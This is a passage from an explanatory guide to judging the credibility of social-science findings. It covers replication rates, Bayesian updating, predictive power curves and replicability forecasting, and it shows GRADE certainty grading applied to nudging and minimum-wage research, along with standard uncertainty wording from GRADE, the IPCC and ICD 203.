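Abatayo and colleagues, in *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, found little sign that findings which passed one of these checks usually passed the others. The correlations between reproducibility, robustness and replicability were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The correlation between reproducibility and robustness is probably misleading, because the teams chose claims for robustness testing partly on whether they had reproduced. Education had the highest replication rate of any field but the lowest reproducibility rate, at 25%, while economics had the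 lowest replication rate and one of the highest reproducibility rates, at 70%. Learning that a paper's code runs correctly should therefore make an assistant more confident in the paper's arithmetic, but hardly more confident that a new study would find the same result.

### From a significant result to a probability

A replication rate is the chance that another study will get a significant result. Users usually want to know something slightly different, which is how likely the claim is to be true. To get from one to the other, imagine researchers testing 1,000 hypotheses, of which 200 are true. That makes the *prior*, the probability that a hypothesis is true before anyone tests it, 0.2. Suppose that the studies have 50% power and use the conventional threshold of 0.05. They will detect 100 of the 200 true effects, and 40 of the 800 false hypotheses will give a significant result by chance.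 Of the 140 significant results, 100 are true, or about 71%. As a formula:

probability true = (prior × power) ÷ (prior × power + (1 − prior) × 0.05)

Suppose other researchers repeat all 140 studies with 90% power. They will get a significant result for 90 of the 100 true claims and for 2 of the 40 false ones. A claim that replicates is true with probability 90 ÷ 92, or about 0.98. The 48 failures include 10 true claims, so a claim that fails to replicate still has a probability of about 0.21 of being true.

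How much a failed replication should lower the probability that a claim is true depends on the replication's power. If the replications had only 50% power, like the original studies, 50 true claims would fail along with 38 false ones, and a failure would lower the probability only from 0.71 to 0.57. An assistant that reads "a later study failed to replicate this" should find out how large the later study was before repeating it.

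The prior matters just as much, and nobody can look it up. With everything else unchanged, one significant result raises the probability of a hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.91, but raises that of a surprising hypothesis with a prior of 0.05 to only 0.34. It is therefore reasonable to doubt a surprising result more than an expected one, provided that earlier evidence makes it unlikely and it is not merely unwelcome.

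Under the assumptions in the example, 92 of the 140 claims, or 66%, should replicate, but SCORE's rate was only 49.3%. Researchers may test more false hypotheses than we assumed in the example, or the replications may have been less powerful than they looked. Their median power was 99.6%, but only for detecting an effect as large as the original study reported, and most effects turned out to be smaller.

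The formula also omits *selective reporting*, in which researchers try several outcomes or analyses and publish the ones that work. In 2005 the epidemiologist John Ioannidis proposed a simple way to include it. Suppose that researchers turn one in five null results into significant ones. They will then report 120 significant results for true hypotheses and 192 for false ones, and the probability that a significant result is true falls from 0.71 to 0.38. Leaving null results unpublished would not by itself lower this probability, because the formula applies only to significant results. But if journals publish only successful replications, a reader who finds one can't safely raise the probability to 0.98.

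The calculation also leaves out variation between settings. It treats each claim as true or false, but a pay rise might change behaviour in a poor country and not in a rich one. A failed replication could then show that the claim was too general. The formula leaves out effect size too, so a true effect that is too small to matter counts as a full success.

### What the p-value adds

In the example above, a result with p = 0.049 counts the same as one with p = 0.0001. *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (Vu and Faridani, 2026) instead estimates how large the true effects in a field tend to be, then calculates the chance that a finding with a given p-value would be significant again, in the same direction, in a new study of the same size. The table gives some points on the resulting "predictive power curve" for three sets of studies that other researchers had repeated.

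| p-value in the original study | Economics experiments | Psychology | Social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 19% | 16% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 22% | 10% |
| 0.01 | 40% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.005 | 46% | 44% | 33% |

These figures are low because a result near the threshold can easily fail to repeat, even when the effect is real. If a result only just reaches p = 0.05 and the true effect is exactly as large as the study found, a second study of the same size has a 50% chance of reaching the threshold. Results near the threshold usually owe something to luck, so the true effect tends to be smaller and the chance lower. For an 80% chance, the original p-value has to be about 0.0001 or less. A larger second study has a better chance. In a bigger collection of economics papers, the chance at p = 0.05 was 34% for randomised trials and 43% to 50% for studies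 of natural comparisons, such as neighbouring states with different laws.

SCORE's replication rate of about half is higher than most rates in the table, partly because its replications were larger. The median sample was 206 in the original studies and 545 in the replications. Vu and Faridani estimate that the sample sizes in earlier replication projects raised success rates by 30–36% compared with replications of the original size. A base rate therefore depends on how the studies were replicated as well as on the kind of study.

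For example, if the experiment on background music compared two groups of 20 students and found d = 0.9, its p-value was about 0.007. The psychology curve then gives roughly a 40% chance that another experiment on 40 students would find a significant effect in the same direction. An assistant can work out this estimate from the abstract alone, and it is more informative than "more research is needed".

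Vu and Faridani also show that a failed replication of the same size as the original study is much less informative than a successful one. They call an effect a "near null" if it is so small that a study of the original size would detect it less than 5% of the time. The effect in an economics experiment with p = 0.05 has a 16% chance of being a near null. A successful replication lowers that to 2%, but a failed one raises it only to 21%. For the experiments from *Nature* and *Science*, the probability starts at 76%, falls to 21% after a success and rises to 82% after a failure.

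To test the method, Vu and Faridani adjusted it for the replications' actual sample sizes and compared its forecasts with prediction markets, in which researchers had bet on the outcomes. Across 70 studies, the curves had a Brier score of 0.216 and the markets 0.220, against 0.25 for a constant guess of 50%. The gap is too small to mean much, and it varied by field, with the curves doing better in economics and the markets doing better on the *Nature* and *Science* experiments. Still, a method that cost almost nothing and used only the reported statistics did about as well as experts who could read the papers and draw on their knowledge of the subject.

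### Forecasts by people

An assistant would have a better starting point than a flat 49% if people could reliably predict which findings will replicate. SCORE tried two methods of predicting replication. In repliCATS, small groups discussed each claim and gave estimates, which the organisers combined. In Replication Markets, people traded contracts that paid out if a claim replicated, and the organisers read the price as a probability.

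*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody and colleagues) reports median accuracies of 68% for repliCATS and 73% for the markets across several ways of combining the forecasts. The figures usually quoted, 78% and 76%, are the best results among those ways. People made forecasts for about 3,000 papers, but only 37 replications were available to check them against. With so few, a score of 76% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from about 60% to 87%. Both methods were still useful for ranking claims. Given one claim that replicated and one that did not, they ranked the pair correctly about three times in four.

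Abatayo and colleagues found that forecasts by people and machines had a median correlation of only 0.23 with outcomes across SCORE. Other evidence also suggests that people have limited skill. In the comparison by Vu and Faridani, the market forecasts were too optimistic about replication. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, tested markets on classic findings in social psychology and decision-making. They concluded that markets can predict replication to some extent, but that running the replication is much more informative.

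### Forecasts by machines

SCORE's automated systems did worse. Three teams built systems that used features such as a paper's statistics, text and links to other research. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that these systems matched the general spread of human judgements modestly well but failed to distinguish replicable claims from the rest.

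Combining people with machines has not clearly helped either. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained simple trading programs on 402 past replications and let them bet on 30 new claims, alone or alongside researchers. Trading alone, the programs predicted that every claim would replicate, and were right about 17. The mixed markets were right about 16. The mixed markets beat the programs in four of six fields on a finer measure, the average gap between the final price and the outcome. But in psychology, researchers trading without programs did best. The markets ran in 2023, and the programs were not language models.

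More recent systems have improved. In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched the Predicting Replicability Challenge, a public competition open to any automated method, including language models and agents built on them. Teams received a short statement of each claim, with its effect size and p-value where available, and estimated the probability that it would replicate. In the first round, ten teams assessed 132 claims, and the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports that none of them beat a constant guess of 50%. The organisers then released the answers for training. *Predicting Replicability Challenge*, a preprint on the first two rounds, reports that all 15 teams in the second round beat the constant guess on 130 new claims, and that median accuracy rose from 51% to 63%.

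The third round, in 2026, used 41 claims about health behaviour, and only eight of 15 teams beat the constant guess. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports discrimination and calibration separately. Discrimination held up fairly well, since 61% of the claims that teams rated highest replicated, compared with 29% of those they rated lowest. In the second round the figures were 78% and 33%. Calibration fell more, perhaps because the teams had learned from rounds in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, while only 46% did in the third. A language model trained on text about SCORE could make the same mistake of applying a base rate from one group of studies to another.

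These scores are for each team's best set of forecasts, so they slightly overstate the teams' accuracy. They also measure whole systems built for the purpose, so they don't show how accurate a current chat model would be if a user just asked it. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* sets a Brier score consistently below 0.20 as the threshold for automated forecasts to be a practical way of evaluating research. Anyone testing a newer model also has to use new replications, because SCORE's results are now public and may be in the model's training data.

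Language models are better at the related task of predicting experimental results. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes research in which GPT-4, now several generations old, predicted the direction and relative size of effects in many social science experiments, including unpublished ones, often more reliably than human experts. General forecasting has improved since then. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) cites a report that AI models probably now match the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, a standard forecasting test. A model with this ability might give a better prior than a field-wide average. But the 2025 review also mentions weaknesses in predicting field experiments that involve gender, ethnicity or social norms, the subjects on which users most need an impartial estimate.

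For now, an assistant should start from the base rate and adjust it for the study's p-value and size. It should give much less weight to its own impression that a finding "sounds right" until someone has tested such impressions on replications the model has not seen.

### When the base rate does not apply

Any finding belongs to many groups, and each group may have a different replication rate. The music experiment is a psychology study, a small-sample study, an attraction study and a study with p below 0.01. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these groups the *reference class problem*. A narrow group resembles the case more closely but usually contains fewer replications, as with the 13 education papers in SCORE. A reasonable compromise is to start with a broad group and adjust for features known to correlate with replication, such as the p-value.

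A more serious mistake is to apply the replication rate for a single paper to a finding that dozens of studies support. Suppose a user asks whether men and women differ in how much they value looks. Replying that "only about half of psychology findings replicate" would be reflexive hedging, because that figure applies to a single positive result from an ordinary paper, and many researchers have already repeated the surveys on this question in different countries.

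Further evidence quickly outweighs the starting odds. In the earlier example, a significant result from a replication with 90% power is 18 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false (0.9 ÷ 0.05), so each independent success multiplies the odds by 18. A claim with a starting probability of 0.1 has odds of 1 to 9. One success raises the odds to 2 to 1, and a second raises them to 36 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. After two successes, it makes little difference whether the assistant started at 0.1 or 0.3.

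This works only if the studies are independent and readers can see the failures as well as the successes. Ten surveys that share a misleading question provide much less evidence than ten separate tests, and a meta-analysis of selectively published studies can give a precise but wrong estimate. A large literature therefore needs its own assessment, which can't be replaced by the number of papers or SCORE's 49.3%.

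SCORE's rate also doesn't apply to papers that found no difference between two groups, because the teams tried to replicate only positive results. The completed replications weren't a random sample either. Teams began work on 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164, and cost and practicality influenced which ones. Expensive long-term studies may be more or less replicable than cheap experiments. Findings famous enough for people to ask an assistant about are another unusual group, since some became famous by surviving many tests and others by being surprising.

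Finally, the papers are getting old. Since 2018 more journals have required researchers to share data and code, and the Center for Open Science suggests that these reforms may have made newer work more repeatable. There is some reason to expect this. In the formula above, raising a study's power from 50% to 90% raises the probability that a significant result is true from 0.71 to 0.82. *Preregistration*, in which researchers publicly commit to an analysis before seeing the data, also makes selective reporting harder. But Tyner and colleagues found no significant change in replication by year of publication within SCORE's ten years of papers.

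In 2024 *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper that had seemed to provide direct evidence that replicability had improved. Protzko and colleagues had reported in 2023 that 86% of attempts to replicate 16 newly discovered findings succeeded, and they credited large samples, preregistration and openness. The journal retracted the paper partly because the researchers had not preregistered the analyses behind its main claim, although they said they had.

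The retraction means that nobody should use 86% as the base rate for recent research, though it doesn't show that new findings replicate badly. A model could still use that figure, because much of the text that praised the paper predates the retraction. Starting near even odds is safer for a recent positive result too, and an assistant can go higher when the study has a large sample and a preregistration that matches what the researchers reported.

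## Grading the whole body of evidence

Replication rates give an assistant starting odds for a single paper, but many contested findings rest on dozens of papers of uneven quality. Medical researchers have a standard procedure for judging a collection like that. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations, Assessment, Development and Evaluations) sorts the evidence for a claim into four levels of certainty, which is GRADE's name for strength of evidence. According to Cochrane's handbook, over 100 organisations have adopted it, including the World Health Organization. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* (2017) explains what each level claims:

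| Level | What it claims |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect is similar to the estimate, and the graders are very confident of this |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate |
| Low | The true effect might be markedly different from the estimate |
| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different from the estimate |

These levels describe how far the estimate may be from the truth, so low-certainty evidence for a large effect is compatible with a smaller effect or no effect.

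### From a question to a grade

Graders first make the question specific by naming a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome. "Do reminders work?" might become "Among employees, does a reminder letter, compared with no letter, raise pension savings after a year?" They then grade each outcome separately, because there may be good evidence that a letter gets people to enrol but poor evidence that it leaves them with more money.

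Reviewers also decide which claim they are rating. *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) separates certainty that an effect exists from certainty that it is large enough to matter. In one of its examples, corticosteroids prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 pneumonia patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 52. The whole interval lies above zero, so the evidence for some benefit is precise. But if a benefit must be at least 10 prevented deaths per 1,000 to matter, the interval includes benefits that are too small, and the grade falls. Similarly, an assistant might be more certain that any job losses from minimum wages are small than that they occur at all.

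The starting level depends on the study design. Randomised trials start at high, because chance decides who gets the treatment. Observational studies start at low, because people who chose or happened to receive a treatment may differ from everyone else in other ways, a problem called *confounding*. Under a later exception, graders who use ROBINS-I, a checklist that covers confounding directly, may start observational studies at high, but they should nearly always deduct two levels for confounding, which brings the studies back to low. *Effectiveness of outpatient financing reform from health savings accounts to pooling scheme*, a review of a change in Chinese health insurance, used this exception to start its studies at high. Graders overstate the evidence if they start at high and forget the deduction, and they count confounding twice if they start at low and deduct for it again.

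Five problems can lower the grade, usually by one level each, or by two if the problem is very serious.

*Risk of bias* covers flaws in how researchers ran the studies, such as losing many participants or letting people who knew who had received the treatment judge the results. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 15 trials of programmes to get young children to eat more vegetables, with a combined effect of 0.44 standard deviations. Trials at high risk of bias carried 69% of the weight, so the reviewers lowered the grade. If sound trials provide a fair amount of evidence and it agrees with the rest, graders don't need to lower the grade, since the flaws evidently did little harm. If it disagrees, they should rely on the sound trials alone.

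*Inconsistency* means studies find very different effects and nobody can explain why. When there is a good explanation, such as a programme that helps younger pupils but not older ones, the evidence for each group should get its own grade. *Indirectness* is a mismatch between the question and the studies. Evidence on what students say they would do with a windfall is indirect if the user wants to know what retired people actually do with one.

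*Imprecision* usually means a wide confidence interval. For the experiment on background music, with 40 students and d = 0.9, the interval runs from about 0.25 to 1.55. That excludes zero, but large effects from small samples are often exaggerated, so graders also check the sample size. *Core GRADE 2* treats about 800 participants as enough for an outcome measured on a scale, and suggests considering a two-level deduction when a sample is below 30% of that number, as this one is at 5%.

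*Publication bias* is the hardest problem to judge, because graders usually can't see the unpublished studies. Antidepressants are an exception, since the US Food and Drug Administration had a register of 74 trials. *Core GRADE 4* reports that the agency considered 38 of them positive, and that 37 of those were published. Of the other 36, companies left 22 unpublished and published 11 as positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive, while the agency considered only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive. Without a register, graders can draw a *funnel plot*, which charts each study's effect against its precision and may show that small studies with weak results are missing. Small studies can also differ from large ones for other reasons, so graders record publication bias only as "undetected" or "strongly suspected".

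Observational evidence can also gain levels for three reasons. The first is a very large effect. Cyclists who wore helmets had about a third of the odds of a head injury that other cyclists had, which is hard to attribute to other differences between the two groups. The second is a dose-response gradient, where more of the cause goes with more of the effect. A gradient can mislead, as when studies linked coffee to pancreatic cancer because heavy smokers also drank more coffee. The third is that every plausible bias works against the result. Patients died more often in for-profit hospitals even though those hospitals probably had healthier patients. *Core GRADE 4*, part of a simplified version of the system, keeps only the first two reasons.

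Social scientists can seldom use the rule for large effects, because it requires the outcome to become at least twice or at most half as common. If 30% of people show some behaviour, a medium effect (d = 0.5) would raise that to about 49%, which is 1.6 times as many.

### The case of nudging

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any option, for example by enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. In *The effectiveness of nudging*, Mertens, Herberz and colleagues (2021) combined more than 440 effect sizes from over 200 publications. The average effect was d = 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.38 to 0.48), corrected from the 0.45 they first reported. They described nudging as effective across many kinds of behaviour.

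They also found that small studies reported larger effects than big ones. Their own check suggested that severe publication bias could reduce the average effect to 0.08, but they thought the evidence only partly supported bias that severe. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, used a method that fits many models of how results get published and gives more weight to those that predict the data best, so no one has to decide in advance how severe the bias is.

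| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected d | Corrected d, using only the most precise estimate from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Maier and colleagues measured evidence with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For all nudges together, the data fitted the hypothesis of an average effect about as well as the hypothesis of none. The most precise estimates alone favoured an effect by about 3 to 1. For information nudges, the data favoured no average effect by 34 to 1. "No evidence for nudging" in the paper's title therefore means that the overall question is undecided, and an assistant that reported it as "nudges don't work" would overclaim in the other direction.

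Suppose the claim that nudges shift behaviour by about d = 0.43 on average rests on experiments that were randomised and otherwise sound.

| Criterion | Published results at face value | After the reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | High |
| Inconsistency | −1: new nudges could have effects anywhere from −0.48 to 1.39 | −1: effects still vary in almost every category |
| Imprecision | 0: the interval is narrow | 0: the new interval, 0.00 to 0.14, excludes 0.43 |
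| Publication bias | 0 | −1 or −2: strongly suspected, and it may account for most of the effect |
| Final grade | Moderate | Low or very low |

The range from −0.48 to 1.39 comes from the original version of the paper, which predicted that about 15% of nudges would backfire. "Very low" is the better final grade because the true average is probably markedly different from 0.43. For structural nudges alone, imprecision also matters, since the corrected interval runs from 0.00 to 0.43.

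The same studies give stronger evidence for a different claim, that the average effect is below 0.2, because the corrected interval lies wholly under that value. This evidence still depends on the correction, and Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges an assumption behind it, that true effects are spread symmetrically around their average. Since 91% of the published estimates are positive, an average near zero would then imply that researchers found many harmful nudges and didn't publish them. That may have happened, but if most nudges do very little and a few work very well, the published results could look much the same with little bias.

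The article also calculates that the nudges with positive true effects average 0.26 or 0.44, depending on the model. These averages offer limited reassurance, because any spread of effects around zero includes some positive ones, and their average must be positive. They would help a policymaker only if someone could predict which nudges have positive effects. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected to both the original average and the corrected one, arguing that an average over such different interventions means little. Maier and colleagues had themselves written that some nudges might work. An assistant asked about pension enrolment should therefore look for trials of pension enrolment and use the average for nudges in general only as background.

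Evidence that needs no statistical correction also points to smaller effects. Two US government "nudge units" kept complete records of their trials, including the disappointing ones. Their nudges changed behaviour by an average of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in academic journals, according to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review. Some of the gap may reflect differences in what the two groups tried, and Data Colada found that removing a single doubtful paper about bananas cut the academic average to 6.4. A working paper listed by New Economics Papers (2025) pooled earlier meta-analyses of nudges and other ways of changing behaviour. It put the corrected average at 0.063 and found strong evidence that it was above zero. In another synthesis of meta-analyses, described in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, the average fell from 0.27 to 0.004 after correcting for small studies. These syntheses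 draw on many of the same experiments, so they aren't independent confirmations. The average nudge probably has an effect, but a much smaller one than 0.43.

### Comparing meta-analyses with large replications

The first average also looks too high in literatures other than nudging. In 2020 Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared meta-analyses of 15 psychological effects with large, preregistered, multi-laboratory replications of the same effects. On average, the meta-analyses gave effects almost three times as large as the replications did. Statistical corrections for publication bias didn't close the gap, which the researchers took as a sign that the corrections work poorly.

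*The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature* (Lewis, Mathur and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed the 15 pairs and drew a milder conclusion. Effects that were larger in the meta-analyses also tended to be larger in the replications (r = 0.72), so the meta-analyses were informative about which effects are strong, even if they exaggerated all of them. A further analysis applied an extreme correction to 13 of the meta-analyses by discarding every significant result in the expected direction. The average estimate fell from 0.39 to 0.17. In eight of the 13, the corrected estimate was still larger than the replication's, which suggests that publication bias can't fully explain the gap.

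The replications may have understated some effects because many used the same materials everywhere, while the original researchers adapted theirs to the people they were studying. One replication tested whether imagining a conversation with a member of another group makes people more willing to meet such a person. The original experiment asked British non-Muslim students about British Muslims. The replication used Muslims as the other group at 34 of its 35 sites, although the sites were in nine countries and prejudice against Muslims probably varies between them. Small details of method can change the size of an effect a great deal. When Lewis and Frank repeated an experiment on how people learn categories, they first got d = 0.17, compared with 1.49 in the original. After they removed several minor differences in method, they got 0.71.

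Lewis and colleagues also give a line of best fit for the 15 pairs:

replication estimate = 0.80 × meta-analysis estimate − 0.18

On this basis, a meta-analytic effect of 0.43 would correspond to a replication estimate of about 0.16. Fifteen laboratory effects are far too few for a general formula, but an assistant that has only an uncorrected meta-analysis should expect the true effect to be noticeably smaller. It should also hesitate to grade such evidence "high" until a large preregistered study supports it.

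### Where a medical system fits badly

GRADE's developers designed it for treatments, which researchers can usually assign at random, but nobody can assign people a sex or a nationality. Applied mechanically, GRADE would start "men are taller than women on average" at low certainty, because every study of it is observational. The reason for that low starting point is confounding, which can't affect a purely descriptive claim because the claim isn't about causes.

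GRADE's 2015 guidance on *prognosis*, by Iorio and colleagues, is a better model for such claims. It covers what usually happens to people with some condition, and it starts observational studies at high certainty. *Core GRADE 4* accepts similar reasoning for harms that only a treatment can cause. In a database of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, 0.85 per 1,000 suffered a perforated bowel. Because bowels almost never perforate spontaneously, the database provides high-certainty evidence without a comparison group.

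An assistant can apply this to social science by grading a difference and its cause separately. The claim that two groups differ on some measure can start at high if the samples represent the people in question, then drop for problems such as relying on volunteers or using a questionnaire that the two groups understand differently. The claim that upbringing or biology causes the difference starts at low and often stays there. When a literature earns a high grade for the difference and a low one for its cause, a single overall grade would be wrong about at least one of them.

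Other mismatches are harder to fix. Teachers know which method they are using, so education researchers can rarely blind anyone. Doctors can often agree on how many prevented deaths would be worthwhile, but few people could say how large a change on a scale of trust in government would matter. GRADE also starts a careful comparison of neighbouring states at the same level of certainty as a simple correlation, although the comparison rules out many more alternative explanations.

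### Scales made for education and policy

Researchers in education and crime have built scales for their own questions.

| Scale | What it grades | Requirements for the top grade |
|---|---|---|
| Education Endowment Foundation padlocks (England) | A single trial, or all the research on a teaching approach | For a trial: randomisation, few drop-outs and enough pupils to detect a small effect |
| What Works Clearinghouse tiers (US) | Support for an education programme or practice | A well-run experiment with a significant benefit, at least 350 students and more than one site |
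| Maryland Scientific Methods Scale | The design of a single study | Random assignment |

The Education Endowment Foundation clearly separates strength of evidence from effect size. Its guide for teachers gives each approach's effect in months of extra progress and rates the security of the evidence with up to five padlocks. An approach needs many studies to earn a high rating, and it loses padlocks if few of them were randomised, if the programme's developers ran the evaluations, or if results vary for no known reason. A school can see that an approach has an estimated effect of five months' progress but only two padlocks, and decide whether to take the risk.

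The What Works Clearinghouse, run by the US Department of Education, uses four tiers from a 2015 education law: strong, moderate, promising, and a bare rationale. Its reviewers check studies strictly, but the law counts evidence as strong if at least one good experiment found a significant benefit and other good studies don't contradict it. That is a low bar for "strong" because many single significant results fail to replicate, although the requirements for study size and quality should make replication more likely. An assistant that finds a programme in the top tier should check how many experiments support that rating before describing the evidence as strong.

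The Maryland scale, which Lawrence Sherman and colleagues devised in 1997 for a review of crime prevention, distinguishes between observational studies that GRADE would start at the same level. Level 1 is a correlation at one point in time, and level 2 is a before-and-after comparison without a comparable control group. Level 3 adds that control group, level 4 uses many comparison units and adjusts for other differences, and level 5 is random assignment. The minimum-wage studies that compare states would mostly reach level 3 or 4. But the scale rates only a study's design, so a small trial with many drop-outs can outrank an excellent comparison of 50 states. It works best as a supplement to a GRADE starting level.

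### Whether grades hide judgement

Two people can grade the same evidence differently, and BMJ Best Practice calls GRADE subjective. In 2013 Mustafa and colleagues asked 25 people, 15 of them members of the group that develops GRADE, to judge the evidence for 16 medical outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the raters scored about 0.3 when they went by overall impression and about 0.7 when they used GRADE. These raters had just been through training exercises, so people with less practice would probably agree less often, particularly on untidy social science literatures.

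Small choices inside the procedure can change the result. *Core GRADE 4* cites three reviews with different rules for when a study counts as high-risk. One required a single serious flaw, another required two and another three. A study with two flaws would count as high-risk in the first two reviews but not in the third, and a reader who saw only the word "low" or "moderate" would not know which rule had been used. A separate complaint, made in a letter to the BMJ titled *Reorientation of the GRADE System*, is that people often use GRADE to lend credibility to flawed clinical studies.

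The usual defence of GRADE is that people who skip the procedure make the same judgements anyway, and nobody can check them. This defence works only if the reasons are reported with the grade. Cochrane requires reviewers to justify every deduction in writing, so a reader who thinks publication bias deserved a two-level deduction rather than one can see where they disagree and how it changes the grade. GRADE's developers don't want the rules applied blindly. Clarity Research's *Core GRADE* advises that ratings should match the raters' considered overall impression, and that a clash between the two means the rating is wrong. This advice is sensible for an experienced reviewer but risky for an assistant, whose impression may come from how often a claim appears in its training text. If the grade and the impression disagree, the assistant should look for a specific reason to change one of the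 judgements behind the grade, and leave the grade alone if it finds none.

### A grading sheet

An assistant can fill in the sheet below for each claim in a question and show it to any user who asks how it reached its answer. The example uses the minimum-wage research described earlier. The claim there is that job losses are small. Publication bias doesn't lower its grade, because journals that prefer studies finding job losses would make the losses look too large.

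| Line | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | One sentence with a direction, a rough size and a population | Past US minimum-wage rises cost few low-paid jobs relative to the pay gained |
| Kind | Descriptive or causal | Causal |
| Estimate | Effect size and number of studies | Median own-wage elasticity of −0.13 in 72 studies, where anything closer to zero than −0.4 counts as small |
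| Starting level | High for randomised trials, or for descriptive claims with representative samples; otherwise low | Low; Maryland level 3 or 4 |
| Risk of bias | 0, −1 or −2, with a reason | 0: the main worry is confounding, which the starting level covers |
| Inconsistency | Same | 0: studies disagree about whether jobs fall, but most estimates are small |
| Indirectness | Same | 0 for past rises; −1 or −2 for a $30 minimum |
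| Imprecision | Same | 0: many studies, and the typical estimate is well inside the limit |
| Publication bias | Same | 0: it would exaggerate job losses |
| Reasons to raise | 0, +1 or +2, with a reason | 0 |
| Grade | High, moderate, low or very low | Low |
| What would change it | The most useful missing evidence | Agreement between rival teams on how to count jobs |
| Source check | Whether the assistant read the studies, read summaries or relied on memory; this never alters the grade | Read summaries |

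## Choosing words and numbers that readers take as meant

The grading sheet for minimum wages ends in the grade "low", but few users will ask to see it. Most will read a sentence or two and form an impression from words like "may" and "likely". Medical reviewers, climate scientists and intelligence analysts also write for people who act on their conclusions, and each group has agreed on standard phrases. But experiments show that readers often interpret these phrases differently from what the writers meant.

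### Three systems of standard wording

GRADE's phrases combine the certainty of the evidence with the size of the effect. *GRADE guidelines 26* (Santesso, Glenton and colleagues, 2019) has a table of these phrases, in which a writer picks the row for the certainty and the column for the size. In this shortened version, X is the cause and Y is the outcome.

| Certainty | Large effect | Moderate effect | Small effect | Trivial or no effect |
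|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | X results in a large reduction in Y | X reduces Y | X reduces Y slightly | X results in little to no difference in Y |
| Moderate | X probably results in a large reduction in Y | X probably reduces Y | X probably reduces Y slightly | X probably results in little to no difference in Y |
| Low | X may result in a large reduction in Y | X may reduce Y | X may reduce Y slightly | X may result in little to no difference in Y |
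| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain about the effect of X on Y | Same | Same | Same |

"Likely" can replace "probably", and "the evidence suggests" can replace "may". For example, one claim is that nudges shift behaviour by about 0.43 standard deviations. Taken at face value, the published studies received a moderate grade, so the standard phrase would be "nudging probably changes behaviour". After correction for publication bias, the grade was very low, so the standard phrase would be "the evidence is very uncertain about the effect of nudging on behaviour".

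Standard wording describes the size of an effect using the best estimate alone. Santesso and colleagues imagine a treatment that raises quality of life by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, where one point is enough to matter. The confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 4.2, and the evidence is of low certainty. Many people would report "no effect" because the interval includes zero. The standard phrase is "may increase quality of life", because the wide interval has already lowered the certainty rating and shouldn't count twice.

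The phrases have had only limited testing. Santesso and colleagues surveyed 110 people, 72% of them specialists in review or guideline methods and 13% self-described readers of reviews. They asked whether each phrase was acceptable, so the results show what specialists will accept, not what ordinary readers understand. The words for low certainty did worst. Some respondents said "may" could equally mean "may not". Half rejected "appears", which a few thought sounded supernatural, and 57% rejected "suggests". The team had planned to revise any phrase that more than 40% rejected, but it kept "suggests" while dropping "appears".

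Survey respondents thought readers could misinterpret "we are uncertain", so the list now has "the evidence is very uncertain". This change is especially useful for an assistant, because a user can easily take "I'm not certain" as a comment on the model's memory. "The evidence is uncertain" is much harder to misread that way.

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines two scales that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses, *confidence* and *likelihood*. For confidence, chapter authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. They then combine the two ratings, by judgement rather than by formula, into a level from "very low" to "very high". If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, they report those two ratings without an overall level. Likelihood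 words stand for ranges of probability, and authors should use them only when their confidence is high or very high.

US intelligence analysts follow ICD 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It has seven likelihood terms, as the IPCC does, but defines them differently.

| Term (ICD 203's version in brackets if different) | IPCC | ICD 203 |
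|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain (almost certain) | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not (roughly even chance) | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely (almost no chance) | 0–1% | 1–5% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "likely" and "very likely", while ICD 203's ranges meet but do not overlap. Under ICD 203, analysts may also state how confident they are in the basis for a judgement, but not in the same sentence as a likelihood.

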